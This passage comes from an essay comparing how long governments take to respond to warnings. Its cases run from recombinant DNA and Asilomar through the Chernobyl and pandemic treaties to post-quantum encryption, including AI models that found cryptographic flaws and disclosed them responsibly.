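The people who gave the warning also ran the research, so they could stop their own experiments at once, without first having to convince a hostile industry or a sceptical ministry. They also wanted the field to continue, which made them willing to propose rules they could work under. Restraint could put a researcher at a disadvantage, though. Mertz had found an easy way to join DNA in 1972 but would not put her SV40 molecules into bacteria. Cohen and Boyer used her method with less worrying genes and became the legal inventors of gene cloning.

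NIH could also act without a new law, by attaching conditions to its grants. The EPA had to show that its asbestos ban was the least burdensome adequate measure, but NIH had no such requirement. Its director could issue rules based on a plausible danger and change them later.

The field still had little commercial money. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and Berg worried that news of it would distract the Asilomar meeting from safety. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, the first company built on the technique, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. It had $100,000 in venture capital for its early work. A few years later, the biologists would probably have had to negotiate with companies that had much more to lose.

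Congress added some pressure. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the research in April 1975, and members introduced several bills in 1977, none of which passed. Most of the bills came after the guidelines, so the threat of legislation probably did more to make scientists follow the guidelines than to bring them about.

Even so, researchers did not always follow the rules. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory learned of the breach on February 4 but kept working with the clones until March, and destroyed them later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, where young scientists were racing to clone the insulin gene, wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene instead of copying a natural one. Scientists had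 regulated themselves well when writing the rules, but the rules became harder to enforce once a laboratory could get rich by being first.

### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 meeting by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. He said recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group had drafted a call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. The organisers left it out of the statement, partly because some participants considered it a matter of free inquiry. Berg offered a vaguer sentence saying nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available.

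By then, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. According to Cobb, the programme succeeded even though the country had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting. The biologists could make rules for accidents in their own laboratories, but those rules could not bind a foreign army. The three-year lag therefore measures the response to only the easier part of the danger, which the organisers had deliberately chosen to address.

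They also left out most of their critics. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, wanted the public to have a say in who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear its risks. It sent a document to the meeting, but none of its members attended. The narrow agenda and small circle of experts made agreement easier, but they also helped to produce the public quarrel of 1977, when protesters disrupted a National Academy forum on the research.

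### Was the warning a false alarm?

NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. One reason was the discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and plants. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so natural animal DNA was unlikely to work in bacteria. No one has traced an epidemic to an escaped recombinant bacterium in the half-century since Asilomar. The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but scientists have since run a huge number of experiments under looser rules, which suggests that most of the work was never very dangerous.

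The danger was therefore much exaggerated for ordinary gene cloning. It was real for a smaller set of experiments, such as those with toxin genes or dangerous microbes, which still require strict containment. The Asilomar participants had expected something like this, writing that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". The experience was still unpleasant. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg if he regretted speaking out. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, quotes his answer that it had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

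### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of needless regulation, and found 88. Most came from a few critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had become at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist. To judge the science, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then journal articles.

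Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner give the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. The totals for each of their classifications are below.

| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Never regulated | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
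| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The most expensive of the four was the swine flu scare of 1976. In January twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and the bill became law about four months after the outbreak. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because it seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in about one person in every 100,000 to 200,000. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, given what scientists knew. The response was also far quicker than the response to recombinant DNA, so a short lag doesn't prove that a warning was sound.

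The other three were warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; official reluctance to allow irradiated food; and a government decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

The figure of four false alarms depends mostly on how the 32 uncertain cases are treated. Setting them aside along with the other excluded groups leaves 32 other cases, of which four, or one in eight, were false alarms. If every uncertain danger later proved imaginary, which is unlikely, the total would rise to 36 of 88, or 41%. A strict demand for proof of safety also keeps the number of false alarms low, because scientists rarely reach high confidence that something is harmless. At the time of the chapter, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer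 in humans.

The researchers also treated a danger as real if it did some harm, even if critics argued that people greatly overestimated it. They classified acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. That answers the claim that acid rain was harmless, but not the claim that the controls cost too much for the damage they prevented. If the definition of a false alarm included greatly exaggerated warnings, there would probably be more than four. Some judgements are also odd. They listed mad cow disease as an uncertain case, although the agency's 2001 volume used it as an example of a real hazard that governments neglected.

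Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the list so that others could check it. Their work shows that critics of regulation often call a danger imaginary when it is real or unresolved. The list included ozone depletion, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Their work is weaker support for their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

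### From regulated risks to all warnings

The researchers accepted four of the 88 alleged false alarms as genuine. That is not the share of all regulations that proved needless, because the 88 were not a random sample of regulations. They do not include the 1976 DNA guidelines, for example.

Even a perfect count of needless regulations would not show how often warnings are wrong. Suppose scientists give 1,000 warnings, 100 true and 900 false, and governments investigate them and regulate 60 of the true dangers and 6 of the false ones. Only 6 of the 66 regulations, or 9%, would be needless, yet 90% of the warnings would have been wrong. The numbers are invented, but some such filtering certainly happens. Hansen and Tickner excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, but the claim was still a false warning, and it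 led many British parents to refuse vaccination.

Filtering out false alarms takes time. British officials waited 32 years for a proper survey before they accepted that asbestos dust was dangerous, and a government that demands so much evidence will seldom regulate a harmless substance. A low rate of needless regulation may therefore result partly from long delays, so it does not show that governments could respond much faster without making more mistakes.

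### The case for waiting

A warning can justify a rule even if it is probably wrong. If a rule costs C and would prevent a loss of L from a real danger, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance that the danger is real is greater than C/L. For example, a rule that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth adopting if that chance is above 1%. But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. A government that waits may learn that the danger is imaginary and avoid the whole cost. Waiting makes most sense when good evidence will arrive soon, little harm will happen in the meantime, and the rule would be hard to undo.

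Critics of precaution add that it focuses attention on the worst case rather than the benefits of a new technology. Its defenders answer that those lost benefits are often hypothetical, and that inaction can do harm too. Garnett and Parsons (2017) summarise this debate in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*. Hansen and Tickner argue that governments can quickly correct overregulation. The swine flu programme did end within a year, but American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s.

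Britain's Red Flag Acts are a famous example of regulation that lasted too long. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person on foot to carry a red flag at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was responding to fatal accidents involving steam engines, which weighed up to fourteen tons and used narrow lanes, and to lobbying by horse-carriage operators and railway companies. But the law also applied to the much lighter petrol cars that German engineers developed in the 1880s, and Parliament did not lift the main restrictions until 1896.

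*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student article that draws lessons for AI rules, calls the acts a spectacular miscalculation. It repeats the common claim that they cost Britain its early lead in cars, but says that proving this is beyond its scope. The acts can have held back petrol cars for only about ten years, because none existed before the mid-1880s. The danger in 1865 was real, so the acts were not a false alarm. Parliament's mistake was to keep rules for heavy steam engines long after the technology had changed. An early rule does much less damage if an agency can revise it easily. NIH began to loosen its DNA guidelines after little more than two years, and it did not need a new act of Congress to do so.

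Dickinson, a legal scholar, would rather avoid most such rules. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) he argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, provoke wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. He says lawmakers can't know how a technology will develop, and large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. His example is a Mississippi law that made social media platforms verify users' ages, after which the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. He thinks courts can apply general laws on fraud, contracts and negligence to new cases one at a time. He does not rule out new statutes, but thinks they should be rare, modest and general.

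This argument is good when harm appears soon, victims can identify who caused it, and the defendant can pay. Courts can then learn from real cases instead of guessing. The argument is much less convincing for the hazards in this history. American smokers sued for about forty years and won almost nothing. Nobody with skin cancer could have traced it to a particular spray can. If the Stanford bacteria had spread cancer, a lawsuit against the university could not have contained them.

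## Reactor accidents and pandemics, and the speed of response after a disaster

People who would rather wait for harm than regulate in response to a warning are counting on governments to act quickly once the harm occurs. Sometimes governments do. They adopted two binding treaties on nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. By comparison, even the biologists' warning about recombinant DNA took three years to produce rules.

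Those five months can't go into an average with the earlier lags, because they run from a different starting point. In 1964 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works with the United Nations, had already asked for agreements on emergency help between countries. Counting from that resolution, the treaties took 22 years. The average of 22 years and five months is about eleven years, and nothing in this history took eleven years. When a government acts only after a disaster, the two clocks are related by addition:

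years from warning to measure = years from warning to disaster + years from disaster to measure

The last term depends mostly on institutions, while the wait for the disaster also depends on physics, biology and luck. Some dangers, such as asbestos and cigarettes, never produce a disaster in this sense. They killed people one at a time over decades, so there was no single day from which to measure the response. The lags after disasters probably also look shorter than they typically are, since people tend to remember the disasters that led to changes.

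### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at a reactor on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the core had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra radiation dose for the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Investigators found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

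The response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was fast. In May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered other reactors of the same make to shut down until their owners had made changes. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president, which reported in October. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) came out the same month and proposed changes to basic safety policy. The NRC later tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, although much of this took longer than a year.

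The electricity companies also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. *our history*, a nuclear industry web page, presents INPO as a response to Kemeny's recommendations. But INPO's chairman, William Lee, told a public meeting in March 1980 that the idea dated from April and May 1979, about five months before Kemeny reported (transcribed in NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). He admitted that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". By then INPO had begun pilot inspections, with an $11 million budget for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from the companies. Membership was voluntary, but Lee expected that a company would eventually need INPO's certification to insure itself against the cost of replacement power after an accident.

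The accident caused only some of the changes that followed it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that American safety rules were already getting stricter and that companies had already cancelled many planned reactors.

No treaty followed, because almost no radiation had escaped and the faults lay in American equipment and training. But the accident prompted the IAEA to review its emergency plans, according to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*. The agency's governing board asked for a study in February 1982, which led to two sets of voluntary guidelines. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered how countries could help each other, and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered what information they should share.

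### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded and caught fire, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on April 28. About 30 people died within three months. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths, but other researchers dispute that figure.

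The Soviet silence made it obvious that no general treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours. On May 21 the IAEA's board decided to have government experts draft two agreements, according to IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries finished the drafts within five weeks, by mid-August, according to the IAEA. Governments adopted both conventions on September 26. One requires a country to report an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other covers emergency help. The reporting convention took effect on October 27 and now has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

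The drafters could work quickly because they already had the 1984 and 1985 guidelines. *Nuclear Power Safety*, by the GAO, the American Congress's auditors, says that most IAEA members now wanted to make those guidelines binding. Some of the ideas were much older. A history in the agency's bulletin, IAEA (1986), describes a 1963 Nordic agreement on emergency help and the members' 1964 resolution. By 1967 experts had written model agreements, but the agency sent them to governments only as guidance.

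The conventions required very little. As GAO pointed out, neither deals with how to run a reactor safely or prevent an accident, so they would not have prevented Chernobyl. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, eight years after the explosion, and that treaty relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. For a danger that people need to prevent, and not merely report, eight years is a better figure than the five months sometimes cited by writers who expect AI to produce a warning shot.

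### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the top rating on the IAEA's scale, as Chernobyl had 25 years earlier. Despite the agency's added experience since then, its members agreed that September only to a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require owners of old reactors to upgrade them. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the treaty's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

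The existing treaties are probably part of the explanation. Japan had reported the accident promptly, so there was no scandal over secrecy and no obvious gap in them to fix. The remaining problem was the safety of old plants, and improving that would have cost their owners a lot of money.

Some governments did much more on their own. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, and the European Union tightened its binding safety rules in 2014. Germany voted within four months to close all its reactors. It already had a policy available in a 2002 law that set a timetable for leaving nuclear power. Parliament had extended that law's deadlines less than six months before the accident.

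### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The world had several warnings about pandemics. SARS, a lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and killed about 800 people before health workers contained it that July. China had concealed early cases, much as the Soviet Union had concealed Chernobyl, and the remedy was similar. In May 2005 WHO's members adopted revised International Health Regulations, which oblige a country to report any event that might become an international emergency. The old regulations had covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members had asked for a revision in 1995, so the work was already under way when SARS appeared, but it took another two years to finish.

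The response to Ebola was still slow under these regulations. WHO learned of the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. WHO's members then created a new emergency programme and a small emergency fund, but no treaty.

Governments moved slowly even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. They agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Counting from 2020, the amendments, which were the first binding international measure, took about four years, and the agreement took five.

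The agreement is still not in force because one annex is missing. The annex is supposed to settle how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return when companies use them to make vaccines, drugs and tests. WHO (2026) says countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, which was originally due at the 2026 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of its members. On May 22 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. The negotiators met again for two weeks in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

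Rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, so poorer ones don't want to hand over pathogens without a firm promise of the resulting products. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal from the African countries under which samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer would need an access agreement there and a contract with WHO before using them. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains that this proposal and a rival European Union plan both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories under WHO, but differ over where the material should stay and when a company's obligations begin. Negotiators also disagree about whether to write complete standard contracts into the annex, as more than 80 countries wanted, or to set minimum terms and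 let WHO bargain with each company.

### How attention fades

Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the main negotiations, worries that when talks run long, the people who were there at the beginning leave. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she also recalls that wars and the US withdrawal from WHO repeatedly disrupted the earlier talks. The small size of some delegations probably made negotiating harder too. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, said that some countries brought 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have one or two each.

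Fading memories don't fully explain the delay. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, reports a European negotiator's warning that the dispute over access could derail the agreement. That dispute is about money and control, and governments would have had it in 2021 too. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found that a few delegations saw no reason to rush in September, given the stakes. They may be right that a bad contract would be hard to fix later, but the urgency that might have pushed them to compromise has gone.

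Spending shows the decline more plainly. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress gave states and cities about $940 million a year to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 these grants had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half the earlier amount after inflation. Grants to prepare hospitals fell from about $515 million to about $275 million. Congress approved $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, during the epidemic. Sixteen months later the White House moved $510 million of the remaining money to the fight against the Zika virus, because Congress had not yet approved new funds for Zika. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it.

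INPO has lasted much better. It still inspects American reactors more than forty years after Three Mile Island, and every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. It has its own staff and is funded by its members, so it doesn't depend on continued attention from Congress. Even so, Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several new reactor companies are reluctant to join.

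### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up problems they have ignored for years. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a focusing event. In the second, specialists work out solutions, sometimes long before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A large change becomes likely when the three streams come together. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so somebody has to be ready to attach a solution to the problem while one is open.

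Chernobyl fits this account well. The accident exposed the problem, the IAEA had guidelines ready, and the Soviet Union, embarrassed by its own silence, had little reason to resist. SARS fits too, because WHO had started revising its regulations years earlier. After Three Mile Island, the model agreements of 1967 were still available, but few people saw an international problem for them to solve. After Fukushima, the problem was obvious, but there was no agreed text on old reactors and several powerful governments did not want one. COVID-19 was impossible to ignore and WHO could host the talks, but countries had no shared plan for exchanging pathogens and vaccines and little willingness to compromise.

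The theory is perhaps too easy to fit to events afterwards, because observers usually infer that the politics were favourable from the fact that the measure passed. Its claim about solutions is easier to test because drafts have dates. The two quicker binding responses, to Chernobyl and SARS, both built on work that began before the disaster. This is decent evidence that preparation helps, but it rests on only two successes, and Three Mile Island shows that having a draft ready isn't enough.

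Kingdon's three streams also put little emphasis on how much governments are asked to do. The Chernobyl conventions committed governments to telling their neighbours about an accident and cooperating when someone needed help. Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating companies are meant to supply WHO with about a fifth of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. After a disaster, governments may accept a small obligation at once but still need years to negotiate a large one. The 1994 reactor treaty is consistent with this.

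### How long the earlier warnings had waited

Each of these disasters came after a warning. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault before the core was damaged. NRC staff wrote in January 1978 that the water-level reading could mislead operators. The people running Three Mile Island never received this warning. In the Soviet Union, tests in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor, a flaw that contributed to the explosion three years later. A Japanese government panel concluded in 2002 that a large tsunami could strike anywhere along a stretch of coast that included Fukushima.

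German researchers found antibodies to Ebola in Liberians in 1982 and wrote that Liberia belonged in the virus's range, 32 years before the epidemic there. In 2007 scientists in Hong Kong called the combination of SARS-like viruses in bats and the trade in wild animals for food a "time bomb".

The table gives the years from each warning to the disaster, and from the disaster to the first binding measure open to countries worldwide. For Chernobyl it uses the 1964 resolution, because the conventions dealt with emergency cooperation, not the reactor's design.

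| Disaster | Earlier warning | Wait for the disaster | Binding worldwide measure | Time after the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1978 | 1 year | None | |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1964 | 22 years | Two conventions, 1986 | 5 months |
| SARS, 2003 | 1995 | 8 years | Revised health regulations, 2005 | 2 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 2002 | 9 years | None | |
| Ebola, 2014 | 1982 | 32 years | None | |
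| COVID-19, 2020 | 2007 | 13 years | Amended health regulations, 2024 | 4 years |

Adding the waits before and after each disaster gives 22 years for Chernobyl, 10 for SARS and 17 for COVID-19. These totals, rather than the waits after the disasters alone, are the right figures to compare with the 33 years that British asbestos workers waited for their first dust rules. The comparison is still rough, because a warning about bat viruses is much less specific than an inspector's report on a factory.

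## Quantum computers and encryption, a response before any harm

The guidelines that became the Chernobyl treaties were only a year or two old when the reactor exploded. Cryptographers, who design and test encryption, have by contrast spent at least twenty years preparing for a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects the internet. Such a machine would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than any ordinary computer. Nobody has built one yet, but the United States has already set standards and deadlines for replacing the vulnerable encryption.

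### What a quantum computer could break

In older kinds of encryption, the sender and the receiver share one secret key, so they have to agree on it beforehand. A shopper and an online store that have never dealt with each other can't do that. Public-key encryption solves this with two keys. The store publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other secret, to unscramble it. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show that a website or a software update is genuine.

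RSA, one of the most common public-key systems, makes its keys from prime numbers. Suppose a store picks the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them, and publishes the result, 33, with an instruction to cube any message. A shopper who wants to send the number 4 cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The store raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and recovers the 4 as the remainder. The store used the primes to work out that it needed the seventh power, and anyone else who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

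Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, presented a way to do it on a quantum computer in November 1994. The full version, Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Divide the successive powers of 5 by 33, and the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, after which the same ten come round again. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 23. Its neighbours, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, and those are the store's secret primes. (Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries another.)

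For a 600-digit number, the cycle is much too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer could work on a huge number of powers at once and make the wrong cycle lengths cancel out, as overlapping waves can. According to the lecture *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, the number of steps grows only a little faster than the square of the number of digits. Shor's method also solves the discrete logarithm problem, which most other common public-key systems rely on, including those that use elliptic curves.

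Like Szilard's patent, Shor's paper described what a machine would do long before anyone could build it. Unlike most of Szilard's examples, Shor's mathematics was right from the start. Shor also pointed out in the abstract that several encryption systems depended on the two problems, so the early warning dates from 1994.

### Data stolen now and read later

A spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. As with asbestos, the exposure comes years before the visible harm. Replacing the encryption later does not protect messages already copied. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, cites this risk. Digital signatures are less urgent to replace, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

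In 2015 the mathematician Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems holding long-term secrets had to switch to quantum-safe encryption well before a quantum computer could break their existing encryption. He gave a rule for deciding when to start. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch, and z the number of years until such a computer exists. If x + y > z, it is time to act, and some secrets may already be at risk. The examples below use invented numbers.

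| Data | Years of secrecy (x) | Years to switch (y) | Years until the machine (z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card numbers | 3 | 10 | 20 | 7 years to spare |
| Aircraft designs | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 years late |
| Names of informants | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 years late |

An aircraft company that starts switching now will protect the designs it sends over the next five years, but not those it sends during the last five years of the switch. For the informants, even messages sent today will become readable twenty years too soon.

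The weak point is z, which nobody knows. Mosca put the chance that someone would break RSA with 617-digit numbers at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. In the year he made that estimate, a commentator for Lawfare, a website on law and security, guessed that a practical quantum computer was 30 to 40 years away. No quantum computer had broken such a key by December 2026, which is consistent with either view. *Mapping Mosca's Theorem to Your Unique Q-Day Risk Timeline*, by Encryption Consulting, a company that sells help with the switch, puts the more aggressive forecasts at around 2030.

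Officials could agree to begin without agreeing on when the danger would arrive. Even someone who accepted the middle of the Lawfare range, 35 years, had reason to start in 2015 if the secrets had to last 30 years and the switch would take ten. The inequality doesn't determine how much to spend, though, and it assumes that a trustworthy replacement is available, but there was no approved replacement in 2015.

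### Twenty-eight years to a binding rule

Researchers began the search for replacements. In *PQCrypto*, a notice to a cryptography mailing list, Wolf (2006) announced the first international workshop on the subject, held in Leuven, Belgium, that May. On the workshop's page, PQCrypto 2006 (2006), the organisers named four systems that might resist a quantum computer and asked which were secure and how efficient they were. These became the main questions for the next two decades.

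The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, announced in August 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant encryption "in the not too distant future". In *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, the NSA explained that it had learned from an earlier change of encryption to start planning early. The NSA (2021) later gave two more reasons: some data had to stay secret for a long time, and converting existing equipment would be expensive.

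In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for encryption that could resist quantum computers. Teams submitted designs, and anyone could try to break them. In May 2022 President Biden signed a directive that ordered federal agencies to list their vulnerable systems and set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. Congress passed an Act requiring these lists that December. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

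Trump's 2026 order brought part of the 2035 goal forward. It directs the White House budget office to require agencies to switch their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key exchange and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The order excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's own timetable. It also starts the process of requiring many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

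| Measure | Response lag | Recognition | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American directive and Act, 2022 | 28 years | 21 years | 7 years | 13 years to the 2035 goal |
| Main measure, none by 2026 | At least 32 years | 21 years | At least 11 years | Not begun |

We date recognition from the NSA's 2015 notice. We end the first lag in 2022 because rules then obliged agencies to act. NIST was already paying people to run the competition in 2016, and counting that as the first public money would shorten the lag to 22 years. The main measure is censored because no American rule yet requires most private companies, which run much of the internet, to switch. If the whole country met the 2035 goal, the switch would end 41 years after Shor's warning.

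The 28-year delay was almost as long as British asbestos workers' wait for their first dust rules, but it did far less visible harm. Some of the delay was useful because it gave researchers time to test possible replacements. During NIST's competition, they completely broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. If a government had imposed a replacement ten years earlier, it might have chosen something equally weak and had to replace that too.

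AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe problem decades ahead with little feedback on whether their solution worked. It scored Open Quantum Safe, a project that builds quantum-resistant software, 6.80 out of 10 and Szilard 7.24. These scores rest on about half an hour of research per case, and the survey found too little information about the 2006 workshop to rate it. The encryption work was probably easier than its score implies. Nobody could test a design against a real quantum computer, but researchers could attack it with ordinary computers and new mathematics, and a successful attack was usually easy to check.

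### An AI model attacks HAWK

By June 2026 an AI model had found a flaw in HAWK, one of the designs still under review. NIST had asked for more digital signature methods in 2022, and HAWK had passed two rounds of review over two years. It used a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of very many dimensions. The method transformed a simple lattice to hide it, and its security depended on how hard the original was to recognise.

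Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped manage the project. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack if anyone could find one efficiently, and the model did. This cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

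Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers soon withdrew HAWK, according to NIST. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that HAWK was not completely broken, but that longer keys would make it too inefficient to compete. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also quotes him as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results soon afterwards. The model therefore probably didn't bring the discovery forward by much, but a non-specialist could now buy it for $100,000.

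The flaw hurt nobody, because no one was using HAWK yet. Finding it after deployment would have forced every user to change systems. The same work produced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that this attack was correct. If models keep finding attacks faster than people can check them, review may become the slow part of setting a standard.

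### December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption now in use. In a joint statement with two other offices, the NSA said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

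Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said they were the companies that had found the weaknesses, each while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies moved up their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects reports that point to elliptic curves, but neither the companies nor the government had confirmed them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in which British officials did confirm that the discovery was real.

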